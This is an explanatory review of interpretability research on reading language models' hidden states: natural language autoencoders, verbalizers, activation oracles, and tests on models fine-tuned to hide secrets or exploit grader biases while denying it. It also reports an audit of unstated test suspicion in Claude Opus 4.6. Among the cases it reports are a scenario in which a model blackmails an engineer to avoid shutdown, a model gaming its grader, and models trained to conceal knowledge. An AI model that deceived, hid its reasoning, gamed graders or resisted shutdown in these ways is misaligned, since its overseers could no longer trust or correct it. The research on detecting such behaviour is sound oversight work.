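The two modules are trained together. For each hidden state, the verbalizer writes descriptions, and the reconstructor estimates the state from them. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that led to small errors, while ordinary training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its errors on the same descriptions. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer's descriptions drift from normal writing.

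Training from scratch was unstable, so both modules first learned from examples. Claude Opus 4.5 read texts that broke off at random points and wrote notes on what a language model would be "thinking about" at each point. The verbalizer learned to produce these notes from the hidden state, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. The fraction explained was 0.3 to 0.4 after this stage, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

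The researchers admit that their instructions to Opus 4.5 are leading. They first trained the verbalizer on guesses about a text from another model that had no access to the hidden states, so the verbalizer may still be producing plausible guesses.

### Gains and errors

A description can get a high reconstruction score without being true or even readable. The two modules could develop a private code, and in some early runs without the first stage of training, the descriptions became garbled while the score went up. To check the finished versions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The reconstructor did almost as well, so it was mainly using the ordinary meaning of the descriptions.

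As training progressed, the descriptions became more informative on five tests, such as identifying a user's traits, for all three Claude models in the study. Some gains were small, such as a rise in accuracy from 83% to 86% on classification questions about Opus 4.6's states. The researchers note that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results measure progress in training and don't show that the descriptions contain information missing from the text.

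The verbalizer also made many false statements about the text, and this didn't improve with training. It reported the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" in a text that didn't contain it. Statements about a text's general subject were more often true than quotations and names. Given a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a real Korean chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Statements that reappeared in the descriptions of neighboring tokens were also more reliable.

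Removing a true statement from a description usually hurt the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy for checking individual statements. Readers can also catch false statements about the text by reading it, but statements about the model's thinking need some other test.

One way to test a description is to edit it and see whether the model's output changes. Researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the description of its hidden state at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into hidden states, and added the difference to the model's actual state. The model then ended the second line with "mouse" or "house" in about half the attempts. This could partly be because the edit made the model more likely to write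 "mouse" in general.

Another edit avoids that problem. The researchers told Opus 4.6 in a system prompt that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. The model usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference to the hidden state, the model gave odd numbers much more often, and the increase was larger than after a random change. The edit didn't contain the new answer, so it must have worked through something like the model's representation of the reward. However, the original behavior depended on small details, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

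The descriptions also helped the researchers form hypotheses. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. For one such message, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the message mentioned vodka. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

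Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a separate test in which automated auditors tried to find a motive planted in a model. Auditors that had the descriptions but not the model's training data found it in 12–15% of attempts, while those without the descriptions succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading hidden states.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

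Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran tests in which the model had a chance to do something harmful. Such tests are less informative if the model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested. The model sometimes writes that it suspects a test, and the audit examined how often it suspects one without writing so.

For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random tokens from the model's responses and produced a description of the hidden state at each. An automated grader checked the descriptions for references to a test or benchmark. It agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they graded by hand. If any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test, the transcript counted as showing suspicion. Another grader looked for suspicion in what the model wrote.

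In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while programming, the descriptions showed suspicion in 16% of transcripts, but the model never stated any. The descriptions showed suspicion in 26% of transcripts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and in under 1% of real conversations on claude.ai. On ten of the 16 tests, the descriptions showed suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those ten the model never stated any. The model stated suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on only one test.

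In the scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down, the descriptions showed suspicion less often than the model stated it. This is partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long. But the descriptions left out the suspicion even next to the words in which the model stated it. A description that doesn't mention suspicion is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

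The percentages also depend on the counting rule. If mentions occurred independently, a mention in about one of every 290 descriptions would be enough to flag 16% of transcripts. The comparison with ordinary conversations is still fair because the same rule applied to both, but the researchers rightly warn against reading 16% as the model's degree of belief. Some of the results are also weak evidence of suspicion. For example, "Consistent with swebench task format" counted, but a model can recognize a familiar type of problem without thinking that anyone is testing its honesty.

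Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the measure in three ways. It was generally higher on tests than in real use. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more realistic, it stayed the same or fell, though several of the differences were within the margin of error. When they added a pattern for "being tested" to the model's hidden states, or subtracted it, the measure rose or fell as expected on all six tests they tried.

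The first two checks would also have succeeded if the verbalizer had only recognized the type of text, because tests and ordinary conversations read differently. Changing the hidden states is a better check because the prompt stays the same, but it may show only that the verbalizer detects a strong, deliberately added pattern. Natural suspicion could be fainter or take another form.

The researchers considered asking the model directly whether a transcript came from a test. They prefer the verbalizer's descriptions because a direct question may prompt the model to reread the whole transcript and draw new conclusions, and the model might not answer honestly. The verbalizer sees only one hidden state at a time, so it has less to draw conclusions from, though the researchers accept that it could still infer more than the state contains.

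### Reading the state or guessing from the text

The main objection to verbalizers predates natural language autoencoders. In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked whether verbalizers reveal privileged information, meaning anything private to the target. If a hidden state contains the words "LeBron James", a verbalizer that recovers the name can answer "basketball" from its own knowledge, even if the target never thought about basketball.

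The first experiment repeated the factual tests from the earlier studies but added a baseline that received the text but no hidden states. The figures are average percentages of correct answers across the six kinds of question.

| Method | Received | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer with LatentQA training | Hidden states | 64 | 61 |
| Patchscopes | Hidden states | 38 | 27 |
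| Ordinary model | Text only | 64 | 68 |

The text alone was enough to match or beat both methods, so the test can't show whether the verbalizers used the target's knowledge.

Li and colleagues then showed that a verbalizer could recover the input text from the hidden states. They trained a model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its hidden states, then had an ordinary model answer the questions using only the reconstructed text. When the reconstruction used the hidden states for every token, this method did about as well as the trained verbalizer on most kinds of question. On questions about countries' currencies, it scored 82% and the verbalizer scored 79%.

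The third experiment used facts that a verbalizer couldn't know. Li and colleagues invented people, gave each one a country, a favorite food and four other attributes, and trained the target on their biographies. In one version, the attributes suited the names. The verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time, but guessing from the name would often have given the same answer. In another version, the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, and the verbalizer got at most 8% right on favorite foods, drinks, music, sports and games. Its answers matched the original, stereotyped attributes better than the ones the target had learned.

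When even the names and attributes were made-up words, the verbalizer scored zero. It still scored zero after learning about other such people, whereas a linear probe on the target's hidden states scored 25%, compared with 10% for guessing. The comparison favors the probe, because it chose from a list of ten or fewer answers while the verbalizer had to write the right word. Still, the probe's score shows that the states contained some of the information the verbalizer failed to report.

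Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled version with their Activation Oracles. The oracles were trained on the original models, before those models learned the biographies, so the oracles couldn't have learned the facts in training. Average accuracy for the three open models was about 14%, compared with 5% for an untrained copy of the model, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. This is modest evidence that the oracles read the facts from the models' activations. It would be stronger if the same oracle were also tested on the same names with a target model not trained on the biographies, where any correct answers would have to be guesses.

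The low scores may be partly due to the target models, which answered more than 80% of open questions about the invented people but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions. A verbalizer can hardly report a fact that becomes active only when a question is phrased in a particular way.

### Blind spots

A verbalizer's training can also cause the opposite error, missing information that the hidden state contains. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without ever saying it. They then trained a separate oracle on each copy's hidden states. One might expect the oracle trained on the "leaf" model to be the best at finding "leaf".

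On models trained only to give hints about a secret word, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret named it 35% of the time. Every oracle did worse on models trained to refuse questions about the word, and the differences between oracles were smaller.

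The oracles could still read other words from hidden states. When a model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the "leaf" oracle gave a low probability to "leaf" and a much higher one to "moon", and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. A probe could still find the secret word in the oracle's own hidden states, so the oracle hadn't lost the information. Undoing the oracle's extra training in layers 18 to 23 restored much of the word's probability.

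The oracles all started from the original Qwen3-8B and trained on the same questions, so they can't have inherited a tendency to withhold information from the hinting models' parameters. More likely, traces of "leaf" were present throughout the training states but rarely helped answer a question, so the oracle learned to ignore them. If so, an auditor should be careful about training an oracle on the model under suspicion.

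Natural language autoencoders might have a similar weakness. If a secret adds the same pattern to every hidden state, the reconstructor can learn to add that pattern itself, so the verbalizer gets no reward for mentioning it. Bersia and Gaintseva's result covers only one base model, five words and one kind of oracle, so it isn't clear how common this weakness is.

### Controls that separate reading from guessing

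| Control | What it tests | Studies that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a model that has the text but no hidden states | Whether the text is enough | Pan and colleagues, Li and colleagues, Bauer and colleagues |
| Rebuild the text from the states and answer from that | Whether recovering the text would be enough | Li and colleagues |
| Train the target on facts the verbalizer lacks, and shuffle them | Whether the verbalizer uses its own knowledge or stereotypes | Li and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues |
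| Train a probe on the same states | Whether information the verbalizer missed was there | Li and colleagues, Bersia and Gaintseva |
| Change the states but keep the prompt | Whether the description follows the state | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
| Edit the description and put the rebuilt change into the target | Whether the target uses what the description mentions | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues |
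| Compare verbalizers with different training | Whether one has a blind spot | Bersia and Gaintseva |

A text-only control doesn't always outperform a verbalizer that reads hidden states. Bauer and colleagues had an oracle explain why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Given the hidden states for the last 50 tokens, the oracle scored 2.10 out of 5, higher than Qwen3-8B did from the full text. It scored only 1.26 when given just the last token's state, so a verbalizer can also fail because it received too few hidden states.

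The same kind of control would be the most useful addition to the evidence for Opus 4.6's unstated suspicion. An ordinary copy of the model could read each transcript up to the chosen token and write a description in the same style, and the same grader could count references to tests. If these descriptions mentioned tests just as often, the 16% and 26% would be poor evidence of anything that couldn't be inferred from the text.

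Planted facts are a weaker control when the verbalizer starts from the model that contains them. In the test on the model with a planted motive, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made the verbalizer from that same model, so its parameters also encoded the motive. The description alone can't show that the motive was active in the hidden state, because the verbalizer may have supplied it from its own parameters. This matters little to an auditor who only wants to discover the motive.

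## Tests on models trained to hold a known secret

When a probe or a verbalizer finds nothing, researchers usually can't tell whether the method missed something or there was nothing to find, because nobody has a complete list of what a model knows. One way around this is to teach a model a secret, train it not to give the secret away, and count how often each method recovers it. Researchers teach the secret by fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on an existing model. Because they chose the secret, they know what there is to find, as psychologists did when they chose the words that people had to memorise.

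### Alice, Bob and the wrong rule

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built an early test of this kind to study the problem from the diamond story. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 sets of two-answer questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Training rewarded the correct answer when the prompt contained the name Alice, and the answer given by a simple wrong rule when it contained the name Bob. For example, Bob places every city east of Greenwich in the Northern hemisphere, including Sydney. On addition problems, he accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high.

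The researchers trained linear probes only on prompts that named Alice. In those prompts, the correct answer and the model's output almost always agree, so a probe could learn to detect either one. They then tested the probes on prompts that named Bob, where the output and the correct answer differ. In the Sydney example, a probe that had learned to predict the output would return "yes", while one that had learned to detect the correct answer would return "no".

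The score is the share of a gap that the probe recovers:

recovered = (AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The floor is the AUC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, scored against the correct answers. In the hardest test, the probes were trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hidden states for the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was 0.53, the ceiling was 0.87 and the best probe's AUC was 0.79, so the best probe recovered about 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling. When the training and test sets both covered all levels of difficulty, the best method recovered 89%.

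Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth whether the prompt named Alice or Bob, but on later layers some tracked the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe came close to its best score on Alice's questions. This layer can be chosen without seeing any of Bob's questions.

The researchers also tried contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. It recovered 54% of the gap when fitted to Alice's easy questions but only 15% when fitted to all of the questions, including Bob's. They had more success measuring how far the probe readings across all layers lay from the usual pattern for Alice's easy questions. This distance distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUC of up to 0.95, without any examples of Bob's behavior in training. The method can flag an answer as suspect, but it doesn't show what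 the right answer is.

The quirky models are a good test of whether a probe follows the truth or the model's output, but they imitate concealment less well. Several of the question sets ask whether Bob *thinks* something is true, so a model that gives Bob's mistaken answer isn't hiding anything. It needs both the fact and Bob's rule to answer for both characters. Probes trained on Bob's answers also didn't follow the output when the researchers applied them to Alice's prompts, so the hidden states seem to carry Bob's rule as well as the truth.

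### A word, an instruction and the user's gender

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information but deny having it.

- One set of models hints at a secret word, such as "gold". The word doesn't appear in the training conversations, so the model has to infer it from 300 games of hints and guesses.
- Another model finds an instruction in the prompt, such as to answer in Polish, written in Base64, a standard code that turns text into a meaningless-looking string. The model follows the instruction but won't reveal it.
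- The third kind gives advice that fits a user of one gender. Its 500 training examples never state the gender, but the recommended amount of iron, for instance, is the one for women.

The researchers had already tested the secret-word task in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), a proof of concept in which both questioning the model and reading its internal states worked. For the larger comparison, they first checked that the models had learned their secrets. On tasks that require the secret, the trained models did about as well as ordinary models given the secret in their prompt.

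A smaller language model, the auditor, then tried to guess each secret. It was told what kind of secret to look for. It had one guess at the word, one at the gender and five at the instruction. GPT-4 rated how close the best of the five instruction guesses came. In every trial the auditor received one exchange with the model holding the secret, and in most it also received the result of one elicitation method.

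Several of these methods read hidden states. One was the logit lens. Another listed the words whose entries in the model's vocabulary table most resemble the hidden state. The researchers also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a hidden state as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Each feature comes with a short description, such as "references to precious metals".

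In ordinary conversation, the auditor guessed the secret word 42% of the time from the model's hints alone, since a hint about Olympic winners and wedding rings reveals a lot. Adding a list of words from the model's hidden states raised this to about 85%. Similar lists from the model before fine-tuning reduced the rate to 30% or less, below the rate with hints alone, so the useful signal came from the planted secret.

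The results were very different when the prompts directly demanded the secret and the model usually declined. These are the scores out of 100, where guessing would score 50 on gender.

| What the auditor saw besides the exchange | Word | Instruction | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Logit lens | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Words most similar to the hidden state | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
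| Autoencoder, descriptions of features | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| Autoencoder, words linked to features | 2.9 | 42.5 | 60.7 |
| Reply written with noise added to the hidden states | 1.4 | 16.8 | 57.1 |
| Model's continuation of a reply begun for it | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Model's version of the user's next message | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

The last two methods use only text, and they revealed the instruction and the gender almost every time. They probably work because of how the models learned secrecy. The training examples are much alike, with a user asking about the secret and the assistant politely declining. They teach a model how to start a reply to such a question, but do little to stop it from revealing the information once the reply is under way or when it is writing as someone else.

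The secret word is different because the hint games trained the model never to write it. The model learned to avoid the word itself rather than one kind of question, so changing the speaker doesn't remove the avoidance. The text methods worked notably better when combined with a request for the word in another language, as one would expect if the training had suppressed only the English word.

Reading the model's internal states worked poorly on the secret word for another reason. A model must represent gold in some way to give a good hint about it, but not to refuse a request. Cywiński and colleagues found the secret active in only a fraction of the refusals, so a probe or lens had nothing to find in the rest. The best internal method also depended on the secret. Broad descriptions of features worked well for a broad property like gender but were little use for picking out one word.

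Cywiński and colleagues write in their summary that internal methods were the most effective for the secret word. That seems to describe earlier versions of the models, which were trained without any unrelated conversation. The scores above come from models trained on ten times as much ordinary chat as secret-related data. For these models, the text methods score highest on direct questions for all three secrets, though their success rate on the secret word is only 7%.

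### A second persona that reviews the answers

Both kinds of method in that comparison don't change the model's parameters. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) adds a small set of parameters that turns the model into a reviewer of its own work. These stay off while the model writes its answer, so they can't affect it. The researchers then switch them on, and the model, using what they call an honest persona, writes a review that ends in a pass or a fail.

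The test used a copy of the model that adds chocolate to recipes to exploit its grader. Anthropic invented the grader's supposed biases, and the model was trained to deny exploiting them. Half of the answers under review exploited a bias, and the other half did not.

The training examples came from 11 kinds of misbehavior, such as flattery and overconfidence, and none involved the invented biases. A stronger model wrote the example reviews. It had information that a reader of the answer alone would lack, namely which answers came from a prompt that encouraged misbehavior. Dietz and colleagues wanted to avoid the human simulator problem, in which the reviewer merely imitates what an outsider would say. These are the percentages of correct verdicts.

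| Reviewer | Exploiting answers | Clean answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the persona | 0.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 |
| An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1 | 98.3 | 72.2 |
| Persona | 96.6 | 95.3 | 96.0 |
| Persona, trained without related topics | 96.3 | 95.6 | 96.0 |
| Persona that keeps the original hidden states | 78.0 | 91.5 | 84.8 |
| Persona with both restrictions | 96.6 | 78.0 | 87.3 |

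The ordinary Llama had no information about the invented biases but still caught almost half of the answers that exploited them, so a good part of the misbehavior was visible in the text. It also had no training as a reviewer, so some of the remaining gap may come from that training rather than from access to the model's knowledge. A fairer comparison would give an ordinary Llama the same persona and have it judge the same answers.

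The written reviews are better evidence. One explained that the model had mentioned a country's population because its grader favors such details in parentheses. Many others named the fictional Oxford study that the biases supposedly came from. When the researchers switched on the persona in an empty conversation and asked it to describe itself, it often listed biases from the model's training. An outsider couldn't have guessed these, so the persona got them from the model's parameters.

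It is less clear that the persona reads what the model was "thinking" as it wrote the answer. In the two best versions, the added parameters also process the answer again from the start, which changes its hidden states. The versions that keep the original hidden states did worse. The persona may score highly mainly because it can recognise an exploited bias when it rereads the answer, and that may be enough for an auditor.

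Dietz and colleagues compared the persona with linear probes on Qwen3-14B. The persona was right 93.9% of the time on topics from the training and 90.6% on new topics, compared with 88.2% and 81.0% for the probes. The persona was very bad at detecting invented statistics unless its training had included them, possibly because a model that makes up a number may not represent it as false. The researchers trained each version only once and reported its best result from two to four ways of asking, so the percentages could change if the experiment were repeated.

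### Facts that developers trained models to withhold

Some widely used models already withhold facts, though nobody trained them to do so for an experiment. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies open models that Chinese developers trained to withhold or misstate facts about politically sensitive subjects, such as the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989 and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The models sometimes correctly answer questions they usually get wrong, so they hold at least some of the facts.

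This time the researchers first had to establish which facts the model might be hiding. They took 90 questions that Qwen3-32B mostly answered badly and had GPT-4.1-mini, a model without this training, answer each one 20 times. They kept statements that appeared in at least three of the answers and that another model judged correct, which gave more than 1,500 facts. The list depends on the accuracy of those two models, and a Qwen model may never have learned some of the facts. The choice of questions also makes the test somewhat easier, because the researchers preferred questions that the model sometimes answers truthfully over ones it always declines.

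Having the model write the user's side of the conversation worked best for all three planted secrets, but it made both Qwen3 models less truthful. The smaller one tended to stop after a few words, while the larger one wrote another censored reply. Sparse autoencoders added little, because most of their features reflected the words in the text. The methods that did well were having the model continue a plain document instead of a chat, placing truthful answers to other questions earlier in the conversation, and fine-tuning on general examples of honesty.

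Over ten attempts per question, the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, revealed 26% of the facts before honesty training and 73% after it. None of the training examples concerned the censored subjects, so the facts must have come from the model. Plausible guesses could still account for part of the increase. Someone who knows only that a government restricts a minority could guess that the restrictions extend to schools and religious practice. Asking about invented events on the same subjects would show how often the methods produce confident but false accounts.

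Casademunt and colleagues suspect that the methods mainly disrupt the censorship, which the models may have learned in one-question conversations. The methods may not work by making a model more honest, since random earlier conversations unrelated to truthfulness also helped noticeably, as did fine-tuning on ordinary chat. The two text methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. No method removed all the false statements.

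The researchers also tested ways to detect the false answers. They showed each censored model its own answer as if another model had written it and asked it to assess the answer's accuracy. The models did almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini, which fits the earlier evidence that a model can be better at checking an answer than at producing it. Asking the model to confess to its own errors was less reliable, and the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

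Linear probes did as well as this self-assessment on the smaller model and worse on the larger one. The probes were trained only on plain facts, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, each following an instruction to be accurate or inaccurate, so it is impressive that they work on political falsehoods at all. But their scores, like those for self-assessment, leave out answers of mixed truthfulness, which would be the hardest to judge.

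### Whether a planted secret is too easy to find

The main objection to planted secrets is that brief fine-tuning may store them in an unusually simple way. A model learns an ordinary fact from mentions scattered among billions of unrelated sentences, but it learns a planted secret from a few hundred or a few thousand examples that all share the secret. If that leaves one strong pattern in the hidden states, methods that read those states will work better in these tests than in practice.

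Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that it often does. They studied 33 fine-tuned models, six of which had a secret word. Others had learned false facts about cake baking, or had learned to give risky financial advice. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 unrelated web texts and averaged the difference in a middle layer for each of the first five tokens:

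δ = average of (*h* after fine-tuning − *h* before fine-tuning).

Fine-tuning affected the hidden states even for irrelevant text. The texts used to compute δ weren't about cakes, yet when the researchers converted δ into words, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were related to the subject of the fine-tuning. An automated auditor that had these readings and could put five prompts to each model and its original identified the broad subject in 91% of cases. Without the readings, it identified the subject in only 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts.

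Minder and colleagues explain this as a kind of overfitting. When every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by representing "baking" all the time. Consistent with this, removing the pattern made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning texts and made two of the three better at predicting ordinary text.

The trace is also fairly easy to prevent. In models trained on false facts, adding one unrelated text for every ten documents weakened it considerably. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, the auditor could no longer reliably name the subject, though the planted facts were then less firmly established in some models. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The objection therefore applies to narrow fine-tuning, but it doesn't rule out planted secrets in general.

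When the secret-word models' training included ten times as much unrelated chat, no internal method found the word in more than about 4% of the direct questions, but the word was still easy to read during the hint games. A constant trace may well be an artifact of narrow training, while a trace that appears when the model has to use the word is closer to what an investigator would hope to find in an ordinary model.

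Bersia and Gaintseva looked for a constant trace of the secret word in the models on which they tested verbalizers. Half of these models were trained on an equal mix of secret-word and ordinary conversations. A linear probe identified a model's word with almost perfect accuracy, even when the model was answering an unrelated request. But the probe was trained and tested on examples from the same models, so it may have learned to recognise each model instead of its word. Converting the trace directly into words worked less well, and did little better than chance for some of the models that refused all questions about their word.

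Fine-tuning can also be too light. Most quirky models learned through a small set of added parameters, as Dietz's persona did. When Mallen and colleagues adjusted all the parameters instead, the average share of the gap that their probes recovered fell only from 56% to 53%, while the best method's share fell from 76% to 69%.

It also helps to separate the knowledge from the training that conceals it, because the experiments differ in which of these they planted.

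| Models | Source of the knowledge | Source of the concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Quirky models | Ordinary training, plus fine-tuning on Alice's answers | Fine-tuning on Bob's answers |
| Secret word and gender | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning |
| Hidden instruction | The prompt | Fine-tuning |
| Invented grading biases | Extra training | Extra training |
| Censored models | Ordinary training | The developer's training |

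Only the quirky and censored models hold facts they learned in the ordinary way, and linear probes could still read the truth from both reasonably well. This is some evidence that probes don't depend on a trace left by planting a secret. The text methods carried over less well, since the best one for planted secrets failed on the censored models. This could be because of how the models learned their secrets, but the experiments also used different models, and a detailed account of a historical event is harder to draw out than someone's gender.

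In all of these cases, people deliberately trained the model to give the wrong answer or withhold the right one, whereas in the diamond story the concealment develops as a by-product of training. That kind of concealment might not resemble either a polite refusal or a rule tied to Bob's name.
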